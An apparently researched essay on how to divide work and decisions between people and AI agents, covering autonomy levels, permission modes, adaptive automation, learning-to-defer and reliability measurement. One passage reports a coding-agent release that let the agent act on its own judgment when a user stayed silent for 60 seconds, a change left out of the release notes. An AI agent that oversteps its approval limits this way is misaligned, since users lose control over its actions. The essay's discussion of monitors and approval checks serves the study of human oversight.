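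Johnson and his colleagues proposed that designers analyse this dependence directly. For each step of a job, the designer lists who could perform it and who could support them. The designer then rates whether each party could do the step alone, do it but not reliably, only contribute, or not help at all. The ratings show where one party needs to see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next or direct it. Unlike a scale of levels, this method accounts for reliability from the start. It can also reveal ways for each party to help the other, such as an agent checking an engineer's work.

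The main reply is that a designer still needs a definite answer about who does what. David Kaber, who has himself criticised the evidence for levels, defended them as convenient and as the best human-factors research could offer until somebody found a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that this is no reason to keep a model that predicts poorly. Wickens (2017) argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could make it more useful in design.

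Both sides have a point, because levels serve two purposes. A level is a weak predictor of how well people and machines will perform together, since performance also depends on the interface, the task and the people. But levels are hard to avoid when specifying who has authority. However well the shop's team analyses how the engineer and agent depend on each other, somebody must decide whether the agent's account has permission to install software without approval. The team can then use an analysis like Johnson's to work out what the engineer needs to see before approving.

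### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) adapts the idea of levels to AI agents. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is meant to work without its user's involvement, and names each level after the user's remaining role. It describes the same agent at all five levels, keeping the model, tools and request (a report on the use of generative AI in the United States) constant.

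| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms or summarises a document when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent agree a plan and divide the tasks; the user can edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's views; the user can comment and request changes |
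| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for things like a password, an obstacle it can't get past or consent to an important action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read a log of its activity and switch it off |

Sheridan and Verplank's scale largely leaves out the collaboration at level 2 of these roles, where the person and agent work on different parts of the job at the same time and pass material back and forth. On the older scale, the computer recommends an action and the person accepts or refuses it. The two scales are closer at the top, where an observer who can only read the log and stop the agent is roughly at Sheridan and Verplank's level 7 or 8.

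Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, and can let a simple one run unattended if its task is narrow enough. Better models therefore need not get more freedom. Involving the user does not always improve the result, however. Feng and colleagues note that when information is too complex for the user to follow, the user may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. They still think that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, partly because small errors can build up over many steps.

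They propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover only one combination of model, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of them changed. To find an agent's level, an evaluator would first have it attempt a set of tasks alone. If its success rate fell short of a chosen threshold, the evaluator would allow approvals, then consultation and so on, until it passed. The least help the agent needed to pass would determine its level.

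This test fits poorly with the definition of autonomy. If a developer builds an agent to consult its user, but the agent passes every task without help, the test would place it at level 5, although its design puts it at level 3. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which is closer to capability. That is still worth knowing when dividing up a job, but a certificate that limits an agent's freedom would also need evidence that the agent actually stops and consults its user.

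### Expert at one step, unreliable at the next

A single level of automation for a whole agent works best if the agent is about equally reliable at everything it does, and today's models often aren't. GPT-6 Astra could run Epoch AI's pilot experiment but misread the results. A single level for the whole job would have meant either supervising work the model did well or trusting its interpretation.

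The four stages help with this because each can have its own level, and they also show where a check should go. Suppose the shop's agent identifies the true cause of 80 faults in 100, and 98% of its changes do what its diagnosis calls for. It then fixes about 78 of the 100 faults. An engineer who checks only whether the code does what the diagnosis calls for can catch about two of the failures, because nearly all the others come from code that correctly implements a wrong diagnosis. An engineer who checks the diagnosis can catch up to 20. Requiring approval just before installation, as level 5 does, may direct the engineer's attention to the agent's most reliable step.

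Having an engineer check the agent's diagnosis helps only if the engineer is good at recognising a wrong one. If the engineer and the agent tend to misread the same logs, the engineer will miss the resulting errors. The team may then gain more from collecting better logs than from changing the level of automation.

Stages are still too coarse when reliability varies within them. In the analysis stage, for example, the agent may diagnose layout faults almost perfectly but payment faults badly. The team can set a level for each kind of fault at each stage, but four stages and five kinds of fault make 20 settings, each of which needs its own evidence. The team also has to recognise the kind of fault before the agent starts work. If a complaint that a button does nothing looks like a layout problem but turns out to be a payment problem, the agent will have started with more freedom than the team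 intended.

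## Shifting control between person and machine during the work

A team may set a level of automation for every stage and kind of case, but it does so before the work begins. The plan stays the same even if an engineer who checks diagnoses carefully at nine in the morning approves them with little checking by four in the afternoon. In 1974, William Rouse and other engineers at the University of Illinois faced a related problem in a US Air Force project on AI in aircraft cockpits. Inagaki (2003) recounts in *Adaptive Automation* that they found situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. The Fitts list didn't help, because often either could do the task acceptably. Rouse asked why the same one should always do such a task, and proposed deciding who does it from moment to moment.

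Pilots already work somewhat like this. They usually control both course and altitude themselves at takeoff, often hand both to the automation while cruising, and may take one back during the descent. A designer who had to assign each function to either the pilot or the automation for the whole flight would have four possible designs, none of them practical.

Inagaki calls a shift adaptive only if it follows a criterion, such as the person's workload or performance. Suppose pilots have prepared for an automatic landing, but strong winds force them to use another runway that lacks the equipment for one. They must now fly the approach by hand, over mountains and under time pressure. This shift isn't adaptive, since control moves to the pilots only because the machine can't continue, at a time when they would rather have its help.

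### Who starts the shift

*What to Automate* (2013) notes that an aircraft autopilot is adaptable because the pilot can change its level of automation at any time. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, gives users similar control. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual mode, in which the agent asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, and an auto mode, in which a second model reviews the actions instead. The user can switch between them with a keystroke.

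Adaptable automation leaves the person in charge, but the person has to remember to use it, possibly when there is least time to think. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, reacted immediately to a warning of high ground ahead. They applied full thrust but forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended earlier, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that a mechanism that retracted the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes at once. This is a good case for letting a machine act first in a narrow set of circumstances, even though doing so conflicts with the principle that people should have final authority over automation.

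A hybrid is also possible, in which the system normally chooses the level of automation but the operator can override it when there is time. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* compared this arrangement with fixed, adaptive and adaptable ones in simulated work with a robotic arm, and found that it improved performance.

All of these arrangements involve traded control, in which the person and the machine take turns. In shared control, they do the same task at the same time. Cruise control that keeps a safe distance is an example of trading, because it takes over the pedals, while a steering wheel that gently guides the driver back towards the middle of the lane is an example of sharing. After ten years of classroom debates, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, agreed that sharing works better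 in moderately complex surroundings and trading in simple ones. They don't count warnings or recommendations as shared control, because the person still decides and acts alone. Sharing also suits steering better than it suits many judgments, because two parties can push on the same wheel, but a payment has to be either approved or refused.

### What sets off a shift

The simplest trigger for shifting control is a critical event. A car's emergency braking system, for example, takes over when a collision is imminent. Such a system senses the surroundings and not the person, so it may act when the person already has the situation under control. It may also fail to act in a danger its designers didn't anticipate. Aircraft collision-avoidance systems occasionally tell pilots to climb when they don't need to. Pilots who are certain the instruction is wrong can ignore it, but a system that took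 the controls would be harder to override.

A system can also measure the person's performance and shift a function when the results fall below a standard. This works only if there is performance to measure. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) points out that the pilot in a highly automated cockpit mostly watches and does little that a system could score. The same problem arises when people approve an AI agent's actions, because 50 approvals in a row look identical whether the approver read every request or none. Even when the system can measure performance, it reacts only after a drop, and a few bad minutes may be due to chance.

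Physiological signals can be measured even when the operator's performance isn't visible. Sensors record brain activity, heartbeat or eye movements, and software trained on data from the same operator or similar people estimates how hard the operator is working. This estimate can fail when it is most needed. In an air traffic control task, Hilburn found that under heavy traffic people's pupils were about equally wide whether they worked by hand or with fixed automation, perhaps because the pupils had reached their limit. A signal at its limit can't show whether help is working. Hancock and colleagues add that badly timed help can interfere with the operator and create more work.

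A model of the operator predicts when the person will need help, so it needs no sensors on the body. Its predictions are wrong for anyone who is faster, slower or more easily bored than the model assumes. Chu and Rouse, in *Pilot Decision Making in a Computer-Aided Flight Management Situation*, built such a model by treating the pilot and the computer as two clerks serving the same queue. Six aircraft subsystems produced events that needed attention. The computer started handling events when enough were waiting and stopped when none were left. In a simulation of a pilot busy 70% of the time, the best threshold for switching the computer on ranged from 7 waiting events, when events were rare and the autopilot was flying, to 1, when events were frequent and the pilot was flying by hand.

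Chu and Rouse then tested the idea on eight engineering students, who each completed 16 runs in a simulated cockpit. In some runs the autopilot could fail, and the student then had to fly by hand. The fixed version of the computer's help kept the threshold at 3, while the adaptive version lowered it to 1 whenever the student was flying by hand. Help from the computer shortened the delay in dealing with events, and the adaptive version shortened it further.

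Chu and Rouse designed the computer in this experiment to make no errors, so the result shows the value of well-timed help but not how to choose the more reliable party. The four triggers don't show this either, because they respond to the surroundings or the person but not to the machine's skill at the case it is about to receive. If the online shop's agent is bad at diagnosing payment faults, handing it those faults to relieve a tired engineer may lead to worse diagnoses than the engineer would have made.

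### Ten minutes of manual work

Shifting control can also give people more to do. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping a person's workload within a proper range, since too little work can be as disastrous as too much. Consistent with this view, Chu and Rouse describe an earlier experiment in which false alarms tended to be more common when events were rare and the flying was easy.

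The best-known test of returning work to people comes from *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand for three 30-minute sessions while watching for occasional failures in an automated system that checked the engines. In one group, every participant took over the engine checks for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, on a schedule based on a model of how monitoring declines. In another, only participants whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard took over. In the control groups, the checks stayed automated throughout.

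All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures than before, although the automation was again doing the checks. The performance trigger produced this improvement without interrupting people who were already monitoring well. It could work in the experiment because the experimenters knew when the automation had failed and could score each participant, which an ordinary workplace often can't do. The experiment ended about 40 minutes after the manual period, so it doesn't show how often people would need to repeat the manual work over months.

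*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance (2014)* concludes more broadly from the experiment that fully automating a task turns it into an additional monitoring task.

### Surprise, confusion and taking over

Each shift can cause misunderstanding. Chu and Rouse warned that, without information about each other's actions, the pilot and the computer may compete for the same task. Their display therefore flashed the name of a subsystem for four seconds before the computer started on it, so the student could take it first.

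A related problem is the mode error, in which a person does something that would be right in one mode of the machine while it is in another. De Winter and colleagues write that such errors are more likely when a machine has many modes and changes between them automatically. Investigators have linked mode errors to aviation accidents and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

*Claude Code* (Alders, 2026) describes a July 2026 release of a coding agent that let the agent continue on its own judgment if its user didn't answer a question within 60 seconds. Previously, a user who stepped away kept the decision, but the new default gave it to the agent. The release notes didn't mention the change. A user's complaint drew 143 comments, and Anthropic reversed the default two days after the release. In effect, the release used silence as a trigger for more automation. Silence is a poor trigger because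 it may only mean that the user is answering another agent.

Taking over also requires effort even when everyone knows who is in charge. A 2019 review that de Winter and colleagues cite covered 129 experiments on how quickly drivers retake control from a partly self-driving car. The driver has to grasp the wheel, see what is on the road, understand it and anticipate what will happen next. In some experiments, drivers with a reason to stay attentive knew more about their surroundings when the car was driving, so poor awareness is not inevitable. Someone who takes over from a coding agent usually has more than a few seconds, but may have to reconstruct a long stretch of work.

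### Agents that stop to ask

An AI agent can start a shift by asking the user a question, which makes the arrangement adaptive, and the user can start one by interrupting, which also makes it adaptable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that on the most complex tasks in Claude Code, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it.

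The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%) or to ask for missing passwords or access (12%). In these cases the user often has something the agent lacks, so even a much more accurate agent would need to ask. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%).

It is a good sign when an agent asks more often on hard tasks, but Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments. An agent could ask just as often while checking harmless choices and guessing at dangerous ones. Testing for this would require comparing how often the agent would have been wrong where it asked with how often it was wrong where it carried on.

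Experienced users also supervised the agent differently. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among those with 750. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but the figures cover people who had joined within about the previous five months, so anyone who reached 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user and may have preferred to give the agent more autonomy from the start.

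In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans, so new users no longer have to switch to it themselves. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies this partly with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. The researchers replaced one permission request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while the second model that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six commands that the model missed, so giving both a veto would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

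This measures comparative reliability directly, and the machine did much better. But it covers only dangerous commands, not how often each party would block a harmless one, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Repeated blocks are a sensible sign of trouble, but the switch hands the decision to a user who may not have been following the work.

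### Autonomy earned by record

A user who turns off approvals after hundreds of good sessions is usually relying on a general record of the AI's work. A long run of correct layout changes is weak evidence that it will handle payment code correctly. In *HAIF* (Human–AI Integration Framework), Bara (2026) proposes that teams keep a separate record for each type of task and give the AI more autonomy on that type only as the record grows.

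The framework has four tiers. At tier 1, a person does the work with AI support. At tier 2, the AI produces the output and a person reviews all of it before delivery. At tier 3, people check a sample afterwards, starting at 20% if the team has no earlier data. At tier 4, the AI works independently within set limits, and people handle exceptions and do periodic audits. A team can also bar AI from a task.

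To choose a tier, the team rates how well defined the task is (structure), how easily someone can check the result (verifiability), how much harm a mistake would do (consequence), and how well the AI has performed on this type of task (demonstrated capability). The capability ratings, from lowest to highest, are unproven, emerging, established, and mature. The team then looks up the combination of ratings in a matrix.

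| Structure, verifiability and capability | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High, high, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High, medium, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Low structure or low verifiability | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
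| Capability unproven | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | No AI |

An AI system that is new to a type of task starts as unproven, however capable it is elsewhere. Bara recommends at least three work cycles before a move from tier 1 to tier 2, five before tier 3 and eight before tier 4, with no critical errors and an error rate below a set limit. One critical error is enough for demotion, which any team member can trigger without formal approval. Making demotion quicker than promotion is meant to counter the pressure on busy teams to delegate too much too soon.

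Bara leaves field tests of HAIF to future work and describes its thresholds as reasoned estimates. The matrix also has gaps. For example, it has no row for a well-defined, easily checked task on which the AI's capability is still emerging. In an invented example of a software team, Bara assigns tier 2 to a documentation update with medium verifiability, medium consequence and emerging capability, but no row in the matrix allows more than tier 1 for that combination.

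The record may also rest on fewer checks than it seems to. If an agent at tier 3 produces five outputs per cycle and the team checks 20% of them, the team will have checked eight outputs after eight cycles. If one output in 20 contains a serious error, the chance that none of those eight does is about 66% (0.95⁸). Unless automated checks or later failures reveal the problem, the agent can then move to tier 4. The team could reduce this risk by requiring a minimum number of checked outputs instead of a number of cycles.

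Like the procedure for choosing levels of automation, the matrix leaves out the reliability of the people who would otherwise do the work. The online shop's payment changes, with high structure, medium verifiability and an established record, would belong at tier 1 even if the engineers broke the code more often than the agent did.

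## Calculating who should decide a case

A rule that counts the errors of both the machine and the person can use expected loss, which is the chance of each possible error multiplied by the harm it would do, added up over all the errors. A person should decide a case if the model's expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus the cost of the person's time:

L(model) > L(person) + c

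Suppose a broken payment change costs the online shop $3,000 on average. The agent breaks one change in 25 and an engineer one in 15, so their expected losses per change are $120 and $200. The agent should make these changes even if the engineer's time is free. For changes to the refund code, suppose the agent breaks one in 10 and an engineer one in 20, so the expected losses are $300 and $150. An engineer whose time costs $60 is then the better choice, at $210 in total. But if the work takes half a day and the engineer's time costs $200, the total is $350, and the agent is the better choice even though it makes twice as many errors.

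Recent machine learning papers use the same rule. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), consulting an expert is worthwhile if the expected reduction in loss exceeds the expert's fee. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) covers several experts with different fees, and the best router picks the expert with the lowest total of expected loss and fee.

### Ranking cases when time is short

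An organisation often can't pay for more of an expert's time. Suppose a publisher's only editor has time to check one more sentence today, and two are waiting. On a sentence about a medical trial, the model is 60% likely to be right and the editor 55%. On a sentence about a local election, the model is 90% likely to be right and the editor 98%.

The model is much less certain about the trial, so a router that goes by uncertainty gives that sentence to the editor. The expected number of correct verdicts is then 1.45 (0.55 + 0.90), below the 1.50 expected from the model alone. Giving the editor the election sentence instead raises it to 1.58. The editor helps most on cases where the model's expected loss exceeds the editor's by the largest amount, and these can include cases on which the model is already quite confident.

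Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved which policy is best for any given model when people can take only a fixed share of the cases. For each case, the router subtracts the person's expected loss from the model's, and it sends the person every case where the difference is above a threshold. The threshold is zero if people have time for all the cases they would judge better than the model, and it rises as their time becomes more limited.

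*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) extended this idea to any number of people and models, each of which must receive a set share of the work. The method gives each person or model a number, called a "shadow price", and assigns each case to whichever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting that number. A hospital's best radiologist would have a high shadow price, so she would see only the scans on which her skill makes the most difference.

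These results assume that every case takes the same amount of time. If some take longer, the router should rank cases by gain per minute. A two-minute case with a gain of five percentage points is a better use of the editor's time than a ten-minute case with a gain of eight.

Okati and colleagues also warn against replacing individual people's answers with their average. Suppose the right answer is 5, half the doctors say 2 and the other half say 8. The average answer is correct, but whichever doctor gets the case will be off by 3. A router should therefore use the expected error of the person who will receive the case.

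### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose that a model and a person each judge the same 1,000 cases.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 800 | 50 |
| **Person wrong** | 100 | 50 |

Of 1,000 cases, the model is right on 900 and the person on 850. Shi and colleagues give formulas for what the two could achieve together.

| Quantity | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | P(person right and model wrong) | 5% |
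| Override risk | P(person wrong and model right) | 10% |
| Accuracy of perfect routing | P(model right) + opportunity | 95% |

Routing can improve on the better of the two by at most the smaller of the opportunity and the override risk, which is five percentage points here. The gain also can't exceed the better party's error rate, so if a model is right on 99% of cases, even perfect routing to a person can add at most one point.

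A real router makes mistakes. Suppose it sends the person 40 of the 50 cases that only the person gets right, but also 30 of the 100 that only the model gets right. It gains 40 correct decisions and loses 30, so the total rises from 900 to 910, or 91%. In general:

gain = (share of the opportunity sent × opportunity) − (share of the override risk sent × override risk)

Here the net gain is 80% of 5 points minus 30% of 10 points, or one point. Because the override risk is twice the opportunity, the router gains only if it sends the person the cases that only the person gets right at more than twice the rate of those that only the model gets right. Sending 40 cases of each kind would gain nothing, and sending cases at random would make the results worse.

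The router will also send the person cases where the choice between human and AI makes no difference to accuracy. If there are 130 of those, the person reviews 200 cases to produce ten more correct decisions. At $5 a review, each additional correct decision costs $100, so the arrangement is worthwhile only if an average error costs more than $100.

### Unequal errors

Suppose the cases are scans, the question is whether the patient has a disease, and missing the disease does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. Of the 50 cases that only the person gets right, the model misses the disease in 20 and raises a false alarm in 30. Of the 100 that only the model gets right, the person misses the disease in 5 and raises a false alarm in 95. The 50 cases that both get wrong don't affect the comparison, because on a yes-or-no question both give the same wrong answer.

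If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the model's errors in these cases add up to 230 units (20 × 10 + 30) and the person's to 145 (5 × 10 + 95), so the person does less harm despite being less accurate.

The router's effect depends on which errors it catches. Suppose the 40 cases it rightly sends to the person include all 30 of the model's false alarms but only 10 of its 20 misses, and the person misses the disease in 3 of the 30 cases the router wrongly sends. A router that instead sent all 20 misses and 20 of the false alarms would be just as accurate but much less harmful.

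| Arrangement | Correct decisions | Harm where the two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 900 | 230 |
| Person alone | 850 | 145 |
| Router that catches the false alarms first | 910 | 157 |
| Router that catches the misses first | 910 | 67 |

A hospital that chose by accuracy alone would have no reason to prefer one router over the other. If time didn't matter, it would do better to give every scan to the person than to use the router that catches false alarms first.

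### Chow's rule

Engineers first worked on a simpler version of this problem, in which a machine reads printed characters and can reject one instead of reading it. C. K. Chow derived the best rule for rejecting characters in 1957 and analysed it further in a 1970 paper (reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). The machine calculates the probability of each possible reading and rejects the character if the highest probability is below 1 − t. Someone may then scan the character again or inspect it by hand. The threshold t is the penalty for a rejection divided by the penalty for an error, if a correct reading has no penalty.

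If a misread character costs $1 and an inspection costs 20 cents, t is 0.2 and the machine should read only characters it has at least an 80% chance of reading correctly. Of every five characters at exactly 80%, it would misread one on average, at a cost of $1. Rejecting all five for inspection also costs $1, so the machine does equally well either way. Below 80%, rejecting is cheaper. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the machine only needs to determine which side of the threshold the probability falls on, so the difference between 88% and 96% doesn't matter.

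Chow showed that the first rejections prevent the most errors per character rejected. As the error rate falls, the machine has to reject more characters to avoid each additional error, including many it would have read correctly.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off if the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. For example, a machine that is overconfident about sevens could have a stricter threshold for them.

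Chow's rule also gives every rejection the same penalty. That is reasonable if a person can read almost any character the machine rejects, but in medicine the doctor may find the same cases hard. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, it may be better for the model to decide despite its uncertainty.

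### Triage by predicted error

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, estimated how likely doctors and an algorithm were to be wrong on each case. The task was to decide from photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors examine for damage caused by diabetes, whether a patient needed to see a specialist. The researchers took the verdict that several doctors reached after discussion as the right answer. By that standard, individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%.

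The researchers then trained two more neural networks. One predicted where doctors would disagree, as a sign of likely human error, and the other predicted where the algorithm would be wrong. They ranked the photographs by the difference between the two predictions, gave the algorithm the ones where its advantage was greatest, and left the rest to doctors. The best division reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. Ranking only by the algorithm's uncertainty also beat full automation and doctors working alone, but by less.

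Doctors were more reliable than the algorithm on only about 5% of the photographs. Part of the improvement came from second opinions, which doctors had time to give because the algorithm handled some of the photographs. If doctors have time for 1,000 readings and the algorithm takes over 600 of 1,000 photographs, the doctors can read each of the remaining 400 two or three times. The 3.5% therefore reflects both better matching of cases to judges and more human effort on each remaining case. The experiment used grades that doctors had already given, so it didn't test how they would work if they received only the difficult photographs.

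Raghu and colleagues also considered planners who regard an algorithm's error as worse than a doctor's. Such a planner can multiply the algorithm's expected loss by a weight, λ. In the 1,000-case example, the model makes 100 errors and the person 150, so any weight above 1.5 favours the person if one of them must take every case. Case-by-case triage can still assign some cases to the algorithm. The researchers found that the algorithm made no errors on a set containing 44% of the photographs, so automating that set would have been right at any weight. A planner who compared only the totals would have missed this opportunity, though the absence of errors in a sample does not guarantee their absence in later use.

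### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, developers train a model both to answer and to recognise when to hand a case over. Madras and colleagues defined a loss for the whole system, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, allowed for an added cost of consulting the person. Together these give:

Loss = average of [(1 − s) × ℓ(m, y) + s × (ℓ(h, y) + c)]

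For each case, s is 0 if the model keeps it and 1 if the person receives it. The model's answer is m, the person's is h and the truth is y. The function ℓ measures the harm done by a wrong answer, and c is the penalty for using the person's time. The total loss therefore includes the harm from the model's errors on the cases it keeps, and the harm from the person's errors plus the time penalty on the rest. If the person's part of this loss is the same for every case, the problem becomes the one that Chow solved. If all errors are equally bad and c is 0, Mozannar and Sontag's best rule is to hand over a case when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer.

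Training the model and the router together can be better than training the model first. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which the model can separate two classes only with a straight line, and the expert is always right on the larger of two groups of cases. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and will probably fit neither. If the two are trained together, the router can send the larger group to the expert, and the model only has to fit the smaller one. Okati and colleagues proved more generally that the best model for full automation can be the wrong one for sharing work with humans, because its training balanced accuracy on the cases it will decide against accuracy on cases it never will.

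Mozannar and Sontag expect that adapting the model to the expert will help most when the model or its training data is limited. An organisation that rents a large general model usually can't retrain it this way, but it can still train a router.

Training on this loss directly is hard because the number of errors changes in jumps, which leaves training no slope to follow. Mozannar and Sontag used a smooth substitute that treats "hand over" as one more possible answer. They proved that the best solution to the substitute problem also solves the original. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes a later result that limits this guarantee. If developers can choose only from a restricted family of models, training on the substitute may produce a worse model even when the family contains a perfect solution.

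### Designing a model for handover

Often the user decides what to hand over, without knowing everything that affects the result. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies how to design an AI agent for such a user. In its model, the user sorts cases into categories, compares her average performance in each category with the agent's, and hands over the categories where the agent does better, without reviewing what it then does.

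One of their examples is an agent that books flights. Suppose, using figures added here for illustration, that 60% of trips are personal and 40% are for business, and that the user books 80% of personal trips and 95% of business trips well. An agent that books 85% of both kinds well will receive only the personal trips, so together they book 89% of all trips well. A redesigned agent that books 92% of personal trips but only 60% of business trips well is worse on its own, at about 79% of all trips. But the user still books her own business trips, so together they now book about 93% well.

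Greenwood and colleagues proved that, when working with a person, the best agent designed for handover can outperform the best standalone agent by an arbitrarily large margin. Finding the best design for handover is computationally hard in general, because redesigning the agent may change which categories people hand over, and the agent may then need another redesign. They found efficient methods for some versions of the problem, such as when the person or the machine can observe only a few features of each case. In simulations, repeatedly redesigning an agent for the categories people gave it often worked quite well, though it didn't always find the best design.

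These designs depend on the user knowing where the agent is weak. If she trusted the redesigned agent with business trips too, the joint result would fall from 93% to 79%, which is worse than using the general agent for everything. A specialised agent therefore needs a way to refuse work outside its specialty, or users who know its limits well.

### Asking a person about part of a case

A person can take over part of a case rather than all of it. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a case are worth a person's attention once an AI has assessed all of them. They divided the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and a language model scored each one. A statistical model then combined these scores with human scores for a few of the aspects to predict the average overall score from the paper's reviewers.

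In the simplest version of the method, the value of a human score depends on the product of two quantities: how much of the variation in human scores the AI's scores leave unexplained, and how much that unexplained part helps predict the overall result. A large gap between human and AI scores doesn't by itself make a human score valuable. If an AI scores every paper two points too high for originality, subtracting two fixes the problem without a human score. But if it gives every paper a seven, no such correction can show which papers are original, so a person has to judge them.

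For up to 3,408 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, human scores on three well-chosen aspects predicted the overall score almost as well as human scores on all ten. Choosing the most important aspects, or those with the most disagreement between human and AI, worked much worse. Tan and colleagues had no direct human scores for the aspects, so they used a language model to extract them from the published reviews. They acknowledge that this probably made the predictions look more accurate than they would be in practice. The experiment used the same three aspects for every paper, so it is better evidence for choosing a fixed set of human checks than for choosing different ones for each case.

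### The argument from comparative advantage

Some economic arguments suggest that people will keep part of the work even if AI is better at all of it. Smith (2024) applied the principle of comparative advantage to AI and jobs in a much-discussed essay, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* explains that, under this principle, both parties gain if each specialises in the work for which it gives up the least, even when one is better at everything. It argues that people stay involved because they are limited by time, whereas AI is limited by computing power.

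The argument works if the model's capacity is scarce. Suppose an insurer receives 800 car claims and 800 luggage claims a day, and its model can handle only 1,000 of them. The model is right on 98% of car claims and people on 70%. For luggage claims, the model is right on 95% and people on 90%. The model should take all the car claims and 200 luggage claims, leaving 600 luggage claims to people. Together they get 1,514 claims right. If people took 600 car claims instead, there would be 138 more errors.

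But the model judges luggage claims better than people do, and people get them because their disadvantage is smaller there. If the insurer could run the model on every claim, it would get 1,544 right, 30 more than before. Wu and colleagues proved that whenever one party is at least as good on every case, the other receives work only because the stronger party's capacity is limited, and that as this limit disappears, the best policy gives every case to the stronger party.

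When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he stressed that he had only said people might always have such jobs. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to the original essay, objects that the principle relies on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is very strong. The assumption that matters most for dividing decisions is that capacity is scarce. The world's computing power is limited, but deciding one insurance claim takes so little that an insurer can usually buy more.

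Computing power could still become expensive if it had much more valuable uses. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) analyses an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work, and finds that some work that isn't essential to growth may be left to people. Their wages would then approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* warns that wages could fall below what people need to live. So even if people keep some work, it may not pay well or involve making decisions.

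The assignment rule can include this scarcity by adding a price for computing, p. A person should then decide a case if L(model) + p is greater than L(person) + c. No case meets that condition if the model is more accurate on every case and computing costs less than the person's time.

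## Measuring who is more reliable

The rule for assigning a case requires the expected losses for the model and the person, and most organisations know neither. They may have a vendor's test score for the model and a general impression of their own staff. Suppose a hypothetical insurer is considering whether a model should take over one decision from its claims handlers. To justify the change, the insurer needs a study that compares the model and the handlers on the same real claims, using correct answers that came from neither of them.

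### The function and the cases

The insurer first defines the decision function as deciding, from the claim form, the receipts and the customer's history, whether a luggage claim needs a fraud investigation before payment. "Handling claims" would be too broad, since it also covers talking to customers and setting the amount. The definition also specifies what information the handlers and the model may each use. If handlers can phone the airline and the model can't, the study should keep that difference, because it will still exist after a handover.

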